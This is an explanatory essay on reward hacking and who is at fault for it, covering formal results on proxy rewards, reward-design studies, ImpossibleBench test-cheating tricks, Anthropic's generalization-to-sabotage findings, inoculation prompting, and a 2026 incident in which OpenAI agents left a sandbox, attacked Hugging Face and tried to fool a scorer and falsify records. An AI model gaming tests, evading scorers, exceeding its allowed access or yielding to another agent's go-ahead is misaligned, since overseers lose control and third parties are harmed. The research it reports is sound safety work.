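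Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, thinks the plan would fail. An agent rewarded for steps on a wearable tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct such behaviour today by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the environment, and trying again. He calls this the "usual agent debugging loop", and would use it on the CoastRunners boat. But he objects that it will stop working when agents become good enough at planning to treat the correction as another obstacle.

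Suppose an agent earns 2 points a day by improving the user's fitness and 10 a day with the paint shaker. Over 100 days, honest work earns 200 points. If the user notices the trick after five days and corrects the reward, the agent earns 50 from the trick and 190 from honest work afterwards, for a total of 240. If the agent can hide the trick or prevent the correction, it earns 1,000. The user's feedback reduces the gain from cheating from 800 points to 40, but the agent can then gain 760 points by interfering with the feedback.

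Byrnes's second objection concerns goal misgeneralization. An agent that plans ahead usually judges its plans by a learned estimate of their value, and experience corrects that estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan. Byrnes compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would be intensely rewarding. If an agent plans to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, the correction comes too late. Silver and Sutton's proposal changes the reward, so it does not directly address this problem.

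These arguments show a real gap, but they don't fully support Byrnes's confidence that any such agent that seems kind is almost certainly pretending. The paint shaker calculation applies only to an agent that understands how the correction works, can prevent it and values the points themselves. Frequent feedback might shape an agent's values while it is still too weak to interfere. Byrnes would answer that nobody knows how to ensure this, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how in their sketch.

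One reader of Byrnes's post leaned towards the more hopeful view that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, so much of the solution would exist by the time anyone needed it. The reader made an exception for goals that an agent acquires internally during training. The suggestion is reasonable for exploits that make a product useless, such as a fitness assistant that shakes the tracker. It is less reassuring about exploits that users can't see, because those don't hurt sales.

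A robot that uses inverse reward design is uncertain about the objective before it acts, and stays away from the lava on its first visit. By contrast, Silver and Sutton's agent, as described, maximizes the reward it currently has and learns about mistakes from the user's reaction. Adding the robot's caution to their agent would help with irreversible plans, but it would also slow down the learning from experience that the proposal is meant to encourage.

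In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that failures like these will become a serious problem again in future agents because people write reward functions in code rather than natural language. Silver and Sutton's proposal partly avoids this criticism because the user states the goal in an ordinary sentence. But a network still has to turn a goal like "improve my fitness" into a number, which the agent then maximizes.

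## Could a careful designer have prevented the loopholes?

A careful designer could have prevented many loopholes, but nobody could rule out all of them in advance. Mathematical results show that a loophole-free reward would have to meet demanding conditions, and studies have found that people make mistakes even when they write rewards for small tasks. But designers can also test a system before they release it, so they may still be at fault for missing a loophole that nobody could have foreseen.

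### How good a proxy has to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper that also appeared as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, ask when optimizing a proxy could make behaviour worse. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) < J(π′) by the proxy, and J(π) > J(π′) by the true reward

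where J is the expected return. In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers what the designer really wants. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its return is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Result |
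|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

The designer writes the same proxy in the last two rows. Its safety depends on whether a clean kitchen is worth 2 or 3, and few people know their own preferences that precisely.

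The table also assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can choose at random, the proxy in the top row fails too. Cleaning only the attic and bedroom scores 2 by both measures. Cleaning the kitchen as well, but skipping the bedroom one time in a hundred, scores 1.99 by the proxy and 2.99 by the true reward. The worse policy therefore scores higher by the proxy, and both policies are close enough to optimal by the proxy that a good algorithm might learn either.

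The main theorem is that if the robot may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. The argument is simplest for a robot that can toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the best policy or the worst. Suppose some third policy is as good as a 60% chance of the best policy by the proxy, but only as good as a 40% chance by the true reward. The proxy then ranks that policy above a fair coin toss between the best and worst, while the true reward ranks it below. The two rewards avoid such conflicts only if the two percentages match for every policy, which makes the rankings identical.

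The problem is less severe if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as those that never act at random in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, and any true reward, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward and still distinguishes some of them. This helps designers only a little, because the result does not extend to policies that act at random only rarely, and many learning algorithms explore by acting at random some of the time.

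The theorem gives reason to doubt that a designer can prevent loopholes by writing a reward for a narrow task and leaving everything else out. A reward for washing dishes that ignores the rest of what people value is hackable with respect to those values. If no Markov reward can express a goal, even a designer who knows exactly what the goal is cannot write a fully correct Markov reward for it.

But "hackable" is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A pair of rewards is hackable even if their only conflict involves a policy that no agent would find. They remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would undervalue this. The definition also leaves out the size of the loss. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote flawed proxies by hand for nine settings and found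 reward hacking in five. The theorem therefore shows that a designer can't expect a proxy to be free of every conflict, but a designer may still be at fault for one that is large and easy to find.

### False readings that look like true ones

A reward can also be corrupted on its way to the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes there. In one of their examples, a household robot learns that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and then shows the maximum reading. They treat badly written rewards the same way, so the CoastRunners boat counts as an agent whose observed reward in the lagoon was higher than the true reward.

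"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" measures failure by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an ideal agent that knows the true reward function. Its "no free lunch" theorem shows that if corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent.

A simplified version of the robot's choice shows why. It can stand in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or bake a cake, where it reads 0. Both readings are true in one possible world, and in another they are swapped, so that the shower is really worth 0 and the cake 1. The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it has to behave the same way in both. If it spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − p per step in the first world and p in the second. Whatever p is, the robot loses at least 0.5 per step in one of the two worlds, which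 is half of the most that any agent could lose.

Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since a sensor that may be wrong in any way gives the robot no information. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that a designer needs assumptions about how the reward can fail. The natural assumptions are that some states are certainly safe, such as when the robot is back in the laboratory, and that at most q of the other states give false readings.

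Even these assumptions are not enough for an ordinary learner. With 100 risky states, its average regret per step can still reach 0.99 out of a possible 1, although the environment is otherwise easy. The same is true of an agent that treats its reward only as evidence of the true reward, the idea behind inverse reward design, if it cannot learn which readings are false. It usually settles on the state with the best reading, which may be the shower.

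A designer could let the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. The robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is as valuable as it seems. If at most q states give false readings, the robot can work out the true reward by checking each state from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. For example, if at most one state gives false readings, three checks from different states are enough, because at least two of them must be right. This works for faulty sensors, but it doesn't help if the person in the kitchen is mistaken about showers, since the error would be the same wherever the robot was.

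The other solution is to optimize less. A *quantilizing* agent picks at random from the states with high readings instead of going to the one with the highest. Suppose there are 1,000 states, one of which gives a false reading, and at least 32 have readings of about 0.97 or more. An agent that picks one of these at random has at most about a 3% chance of choosing the false one. Its regret is then at most about 0.06 per step, whereas an agent that maximizes its reading may go straight to the false state and lose almost all the reward it could have had. This simple version depends on there being many good states and on the agent being able to stay in any state it chooses.

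Neither solution involves a better reward formula. A designer who relies on a single sensor and a maximizing algorithm when independent checks are easy to add may be making a mistake, even if the formula is perfect.

### Contracts that leave things out

Economists and lawyers met a similar problem long before AI researchers did. Someone who hires a worker would ideally write a complete contract, which states what the worker will receive for every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this to a perfect reward function and notes that complete contracts are routinely impossible. Even a simple contract such as "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

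They argue directly against treating misalignment as "just an error in design". Some contracts are badly drafted, they agree, and some rewards simply misstate what the designer wants, but they consider these the less interesting cases. Reward misspecification in general is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for reasons that have close parallels in contracts:

- People cannot think of every contingency.
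- Thinking of more contingencies and writing them down costs time and money.
- Some terms are unenforceable because no court could verify them, just as some rewards are impossible to implement with known techniques.
- The parties may prefer to wait for better information and revise the agreement later.

Some of these reasons excuse designers more than others. A designer who could not have thought of a contingency has made no avoidable mistake, but deciding that further thought is not worth the effort is a choice, which may be sensible when designing a toy but reckless when designing a car. Planning to revise a reward later is also a choice, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say it raises the question of how risky it is to release a system now when waiting would bring better information.

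*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a robot that carries boxes across a room. The robot trained in an empty room, and now there is a vase on its usual path. A reward based only on moving boxes gives it no reason to avoid the vase. Anyone who hears this example will think of adding a penalty for breaking vases, but a general rule is much harder to write. The boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients, who believe that breaking it would make their recovery less likely.

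A designer can even make the result worse by refining the wrong part of the reward. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when some tasks in a job are easy to measure and others are hard to measure, strong incentives for the easily measured ones draw effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a designer who perfects a self-driving car's reward for speed may make the car less cooperative towards other drivers.

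### Is reward hacking structural?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, extend the economists' result to a general claim about AI. They argue that reward hacking follows from optimizing an agent whose evaluation is incomplete, and that better engineering could not correct it.

In their model, the quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among all N. Each dimension has a true weight w, which is how much the designer values it, and a measured dimension also has a weight r in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if a measured dimension had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)w. They call λ the alignment gap, which is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour instead of the designer's real objective. If λ is above 0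 and at least one dimension is unmeasured, the agent gives the unmeasured dimensions less effort than the designer would want, and the overall result is worse than the ideal.

For example, a coding agent has 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests, which the evaluation measures, and writing readable code, which it doesn't. The designer values both equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it.

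| Alignment gap (λ) | Evaluation's weight on tests (r) | Effort on tests | Effort on readability | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal) | any | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 55 | 45 | 14.12 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 94 | 6 | 12.13 |

The theorem applies to every row except the ideal, but with a small alignment gap the loss is about 0.1%, which few people would call reward hacking. The proof shows only that some distortion remains, however small, relative to an ideal that no real worker meets either. In the table, tripling the weight on tests also makes the total worse, as the economists warned.

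Wang and Huang present their axioms as ones no alignment researcher could deny. But much of their conclusion comes from a condition outside the axioms, that λ is above 0, which means the agent doesn't fully share the designer's objective. This assumption is realistic for current systems, but the proof therefore starts with an imperfectly aligned agent and derives the consequences.

The condition that K is smaller than N is also not enough to produce the distortion. Wang and Huang say that an evaluator that gives one overall score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated it is. But if the score is the quality of the tests plus the readability of the code, one number covers two dimensions, and an agent that maximizes it will split its effort equally, as the designer wants. The reward hypothesis depends on the same fact, that one number can combine many concerns. The distortion follows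 only if some quality has no effect on the score. This is very likely in practice, but Wang and Huang assume it rather than prove it.

They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce at least 55 dimensions of quality and 40 tools at least 820. A team that can check five dimensions per tool covers up to 91% of the 55 but at most 24% of the 820. The argument holds if evaluation budgets grow more slowly than the number of pairs. But it treats all dimensions alike, and a team that checked the most dangerous interactions first could prevent most of the harm while covering only a small share of the dimensions.

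Wang and Huang deny that reward hacking is a correctable bug, but their model makes designers more responsible for it in one respect. Designers can use the model to predict, before deployment, which qualities an agent will neglect. Wang and Huang set out a procedure for this, which compares each quality's weight in the evaluation with its real importance. For example, if people who rate answers can't easily tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing but false one, the model predicts flattery. A designer who could have made this prediction but didn't try has less excuse when the flattery appears.

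### How much would a designer have to say?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider much more capable agents and much worse results. They study objectives that reward only outcomes, such as a cure for cancer, regardless of how the agent achieves them.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe reward has to contain:

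bits needed ≥ D / p

Here p is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. If p is small, any single good outcome the designer describes will probably be unattainable, so the reward has to identify good alternatives as well. D measures how much better a safe result is than what the agent would achieve by expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal. It grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer.

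The size of the limit depends heavily on these quantities. Suppose true rewards run from −1 to 1, a safe result is worth at least 0.5, and expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal gives roughly 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, smaller than many photo files. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome, meaning everything a coding agent will observe in the future, might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of such descriptions. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

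The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. People's preferences violate this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that have the same value, and argue that the amount of information required may still be enormous. But they treat different groups as unrelated and leave other forms of generalization to future work.

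Marklund and colleagues say that designers can typically patch any particular failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude beforehand. This is their most useful point for judging designers, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. It means that an obvious repair is weak evidence of carelessness, as with the bin-tipping robot. In their example, a coding agent for a power company is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes.

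Both 2026 papers describe ways designers could still improve outcomes. Wang and Huang recommend measuring more of the qualities that matter and getting agents to share the designer's objective more fully. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a reward with very little information can lead to better results than doing nothing useful if the agent's power to optimize is limited enough. Their pessimistic result applies only to rewards that the designer fixes at the start. They expect an agent could do better if people kept correcting its reward as it worked, but have not proved when this would be enough.

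### How experts write rewards

These theorems don't measure how well people write rewards in practice. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when practitioners use trial and error to replace a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise with one that gives more frequent feedback.

The subtitle of their paper names two ways this goes wrong, "Overfitting and Invalid Task Specifications". A reward is overfitted if the designer has tuned it so closely to one learning set-up that it works poorly with another. It is an invalid specification if the behaviour that earns the most reward is not the behaviour the task calls for. Trial and error can hide both mistakes, because a designer who stops as soon as one agent behaves well still doesn't know whether the reward works for other agents or describes the task.

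*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), by Bradley Knox and colleagues, examines flawed reward functions in experts' published research on self-driving cars. Knox's team also asked those researchers about details. This is stronger evidence than a collection of amusing exploits because it starts from rewards that researchers chose to publish, not from agents that had already misbehaved.

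A designer can find some flaws in a driving reward with simple arithmetic. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre and loses 1,000 points for each crash. A car that crashes every five kilometres then gains a net 4,000 points over that distance, while a parked car gains none. If the designer would rather leave the car parked than have it crash once every 100,000 kilometres, the penalty has to be more than 100 million points.

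Discounting can weaken a penalty further. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox lists discounting as a source of misaligned rewards, along with shaping and trial-and-error design. If a car makes ten decisions per second with γ = 0.99, a crash one minute away is 600 steps ahead, and a penalty of 1,000 points counts for only about 2.4 points now. A designer can find both mistakes with a calculator, without predicting how the car will learn.

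### How non-experts write them

In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested 30 people without AI expertise in their main study. Fifteen watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, blocks being stacked and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then wrote specifications that should produce the same behaviour. They did this once as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end, and once as a reward, by assigning scores to combinations of facts and actions. The researchers checked each reward by computing the behaviour that would maximize it. The other fifteen received correct specifications and had to pick the matching video from three.

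The researchers expected that goals would be easier to write correctly than rewards, but participants did better with rewards. They then ran two smaller follow-up studies to find out why.

| Study | Specifications of each kind | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study, 15 people | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos that highlighted changing facts, 5 people | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Scores for facts only, without actions, 15 people | 15 | 67% | 67% |

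Most of the wrong goals included a condition that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot had put it down by the end. Participants were describing the procedure instead of the result, as designers do when they reward a chess program for captures. Clearer videos removed most of the difference between the two methods.

People were much better at recognizing what a specification would do, choosing the right video 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. They also took longer to write a reward than a goal (about 149 seconds on average versus 82) and rated the workload higher (12.7 out of 20 versus 9.4). Most found goals easier to specify.

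Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are not as bad at writing rewards as researchers tend to assume, which is a fair reading of the comparison with goals. But more than half of the rewards in the main study were wrong, even though the tasks had only six or seven facts, four or five actions and no randomness. If errors are this common when people can see everything that matters, it is unreasonable to treat a single error in a large system as proof of negligence.

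Rani and colleagues acknowledge that their study is small, and a wrong specification is not necessarily a loophole. Many of the participants' mistakes would have produced a robot that just did something else. The participants also tended to say too much rather than too little, whereas loopholes often come from omissions. The high recognition scores are encouraging because they suggest that showing people the behaviour a reward would produce might help them notice their own mistakes.

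### What testing can find

A defender of the designer's-error view can accept almost all of this and still blame designers for many exploits. Designers don't have to foresee a loophole if they can find it by running the agent and watching what it does. On this version of the view, writing an imperfect reward is normal, and the error is releasing a system without checking it.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how a team at Sony revised the reward for an agent that played the racing game Gran Turismo. The team first rewarded progress around the track and penalized leaving the course, hitting a wall or losing traction. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect points for progress without risking a collision. The team noticed and added a reward for passing, which helped the agent learn to overtake. The finished agent beat champion drivers. The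 team treated the first version of the reward as a draft, so it would be odd to call that version negligent.

The same defence applies to CoastRunners, since OpenAI's researchers found the circling in a game. They would have deserved much more blame if they had put the agent in a real boat without watching it first.

Skalse and colleagues make a similar recommendation based on their theorem. Because learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, they recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. They observed in 2022 that some care had usually been enough to avoid reward hacking in practice.

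Testing has limits too. If an exploit appears in one run in a thousand, a team that watches 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, and needs about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. Early tests can also mislead. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy for a while, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A team that tested before the collapse would have approved a system that further training then ruined. The power company's agent edited the simulator, so the tests would have kept passing while the grid became more dangerous. Tests are good evidence only if the agent can't change them and they resemble the conditions in which it will work.

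### Unavoidable error and avoidable neglect

Whether an error was avoidable depends on what the designer could have done at the time and how much effort it would have taken. The small crash penalty was an avoidable error, like the maze robot's reward, because a few minutes of arithmetic would have revealed it. A bonus that an agent can collect by going in circles has also been avoidable at least since 1999, when Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to prevent it. The designers of the bicycle's reward worked before then, so their error was harder to avoid.

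Failing to think of lava, or of a sacred vase, is different, because a designer can't test for a situation that nobody has imagined. Since no one can list every contingency, the designer has a good defence for having written a bad reward, but a much weaker one for releasing the system. Someone who knows that the list is incomplete also knows that surprises are likely, and can keep the agent away from unfamiliar places, limit how hard it optimizes, or have a person watch it and stop it if necessary.

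Whoever releases the system is also responsible for it when nobody was careless. If a cleaning robot breaks a neighbour's vase in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, its owner or manufacturer can still owe the neighbour a new one, because they chose to use the robot and the neighbour did not. Paying for the vase does not imply that a better designer would have written a reward without the loophole, or that the learning algorithm was sound.

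People can therefore reasonably expect more care when the possible harm is greater. A researcher who trains a boat in a video game can write a rough reward, watch what happens and correct it. A company that puts an agent in charge of safety thresholds on a power grid can't wait for an exploit to find out what needs repair, because the first one may cause a blackout.

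## Who is at fault when a model knows what was meant?

When a language model exploits a loophole even though it could have stated what its designer wanted, the designer is still responsible, but the model also has a defect. Reinforcement learning researchers rarely had to consider both, because the classical agent learned what the designer wanted only through the reward. Nobody told the bin-tipping robot about tidy offices, and it couldn't have understood the idea.

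A *large language model* is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, and can run it as an agent that writes programs or operates a computer. It receives its task as an instruction in ordinary words, and it has learned from its training text what people usually mean by such words. It "knows" the intention in the modest sense that it can state it, or does so in its written reasoning. Inverse reward design needed someone to describe the situation the designer had in mind, and an instruction often provides that description.

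Knowing what the developer intended doesn't help if training rewards something else. Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise. On hard problems, honest programs pass 20% of the time, while programs written only to satisfy the tests pass 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent, so the model will learn to exploit the tests, even if it can explain that the developer wanted something else. If the developer adds a monitor that catches a fraction c of the exploits and gives them 0, the average reward for an exploit is 0.9(1 − c). Honest work then receives more reward on average only if the monitor catches more than about 78% of exploits.

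### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models break a written instruction to pass a test. In one illustration, a model has to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, but a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The model can pass only if its function gives the wrong answer for 7, so every pass counts as cheating.

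The researchers altered the tests in two existing collections of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench contains short, self-contained problems, while SWE-bench contains repairs to real software with many files. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers from the same function with the same input, for example 4 and 5. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that the software could pass with the original correct repair or with no repair.

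The instructions were to follow the task description, to stop and explain if the tests contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. Models had up to ten attempts, with feedback on failures. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

The conflicting cases are hard to explain as misunderstandings, because misreading a description wouldn't lead a model to write a function that returns both 4 and 5. Some models wrote code that counted how often the tests had called it and changed its answer accordingly. Others redefined what "equal" meant so that every comparison succeeded, or wrote code that recognized the particular test. All three tricks obey the ban on modifying tests but defeat its purpose, so these models had found a loophole in the instruction as well as in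 the score. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly modified the tests, which broke the instruction outright.

Other tests also found that prohibitions are unreliable. Zhong and colleagues mention a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's model o3 tampered with a timing function to fool the scorer. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios and found that o3 exploited them by far the most, often after being told not to. The comparison used another language model as judge, so its exact rates are less reliable than those from ImpossibleBench, where a pass proves cheating. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a case from a later METR study in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole even though the programmer had ruled out cheating and workarounds.

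### Better instructions and a way out

In ImpossibleBench, the wording of the instructions made a large difference to how often models cheated, as did giving them a way to hand an impossible task back. The table shows cheating rates on the conflicting versions.

| Tasks | What the model was told or offered | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Follow the description and leave the tests alone | over 85% | over 85% |
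| Short problems | Also stop and explain if the tests are wrong | 1% | 33% |
| Real software | Stop and explain if the tests are wrong | 54% | 49% |
| Real software | Also a phrase that ends the task and calls for a person | 9% | 12% |

Both models still cheated on the short problems more than 85% of the time when the researchers removed "pass all tests" from the loosest instruction. So they were not simply obeying that phrase over the part of the instruction it contradicted.

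These results partly support the designer's-error view. With the same model and the same tests, clearer instructions and an exit greatly reduce cheating. A designer who sets an impossible task without an exit has therefore contributed to any cheating that follows. But o3 still cheated on a third of the short problems under the strictest instructions, and the exit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It is difficult to see what more a designer should have to explain after saying plainly what to do when the tests are wrong.

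A designer can also restrict the opportunity to cheat. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but the models then did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored their performance but left the subtler tricks available. Monitors built from language models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems but only 42–65% on real software. In the invented example above, honest work would be worth more than an exploit at the higher detection rates, but even at 65% the exploit would be worth about 0.32, compared with 0.2 for honest work.

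ImpossibleBench tests models on tasks they can't complete honestly, so its percentages don't predict how often they cheat on ordinary work. The results are also limited to models from 2025. Among these, more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Greater ability evidently doesn't make a model follow the instructions, but something in how Anthropic trained the newer models may have reduced cheating.

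### Training that permits the exploit

A loophole in one reward can affect how a model behaves where that reward plays no part. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that after a model learned to exploit tests in some of the company's real coding environments, it went on to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious actors in other situations. They had first given the model information about possible exploits, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen without that information.

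One remedy leaves the loophole open and changes the instructions the model reads during training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) took training examples of unwanted behaviour and added an explicit request for that behaviour to the instructions. For example, where the program in a training example worked only on the supplied tests, they requested a program that worked on those tests and failed on other inputs. After training, the developer goes back to ordinary instructions. Across four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and lost little of the ability the training was meant to give them.

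With the added request, the example teaches the model to write a program that merely fools the tests when somebody asks for one, rather than in response to a programming problem alone. Wichers and colleagues also found that a request works better if it strongly draws out the behaviour before training.

The way this kind of training penalizes responses may explain why. The model learns to reproduce given responses, and the standard penalty for a response is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model can write either an honest program or one that only fools the tests, and it is trained on the second. When the prompt just asks it to solve the problem, the model gives that program a probability of 5%, so the penalty is about 3.0 and training changes the model a good deal. If the prompt instead asks for a program that only fools the tests, the model gives the same program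 a probability of 90%, so the penalty is about 0.1 and training changes the model little.

The Anthropic researchers tried a version of this with reinforcement learning. When they told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still learned to exploit them, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward was equally faulty in both cases, so it can't explain that misbehaviour alone. The misbehaviour depended on combining a reward for exploiting the tests with an instruction that implied the model should not.

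The model may be learning something about itself. If it repeatedly earns reward by defying what it was asked to do, it may come to act in general like a system that defies people, whereas the same behaviour with permission fits a system that does as it is told. This would explain why a few words have such a wide effect. A simpler explanation is that the model links the bad behaviour to the wording that accompanied it, and behaves well afterwards because that wording is absent.

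*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives the simpler explanation some support. It follows up on an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who trained models on programs with security flaws. Such training can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model starts to misbehave on questions unrelated to programming. When Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, the models did better on the usual tests. The follow-up gave GPT-4.1 the same training and tested it under various standing instructions. The misbehaviour came back under some of them, including harmless ones.

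One of these test instructions was the "malicious, evil" sentence, and misbehavior from a model told to be evil is weak evidence of a problem. Misbehavior under the harmless instructions is more worrying, because a developer who tests only with standard instructions could miss it. Inoculation seems to confine some of what the model learned to particular circumstances rather than remove it.

Inoculation also changes the question of fault. Designers have usually tried to resolve the conflict between the reward and their intention by correcting the reward, but inoculation changes the instruction to match the reward. Only the designer can make this change too, and it takes little effort. The designers in these experiments knew what they were permitting, but to cover a loophole nobody had noticed, they would have to give a much more general permission.

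### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment, but they got out, and hundreds of them together broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data. As KQED put it, the models "were told to hack", but nobody had told them to break into another company's servers.

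Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and that 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had broken into its assigned target. The test's developers had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks.

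The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer.

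The agents were trying to defeat a check that they wrongly believed was in the scorer. They could have handed in their flags and passed. OpenAI says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score". The attack on Hugging Face therefore differs from the CoastRunners case, in which the circling boat earned more points than an honest racer could.

If a designer learned that agents could pass by producing flags illegitimately, the usual remedy would be to add a check on how the agents got them. These agents assumed that such a check already existed, though it did not, and tried to get around it. This fits Byrnes's prediction that capable agents would treat corrections as further obstacles.

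The written reasoning also shows that some agents recognized the limits of their task. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another wrote, "The system/user asks exploit target, not external HF", and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent took this as authorization. Other agents refused to take part, and one wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't."

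Such passages are good evidence that the information was available to the agents, but they don't establish how much it influenced what the agents did. An agent that drops its objection because an unknown agent says "GO" holds only weakly to the distinction it has just drawn. The agents in the attack were mostly trying to deceive the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even though they tried to falsify records of their own work.

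### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned and also names several mistakes of its own. It reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found increasing attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code, and to probe the system's limits. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. This caution is justified because OpenAI reports a rising rate but does not report an experiment with and without the reinforcement.

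The tasks made matters worse. The test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. ImpossibleBench created the same situation on purpose, with far lower stakes. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognizing a broken task, asking about it or stopping.

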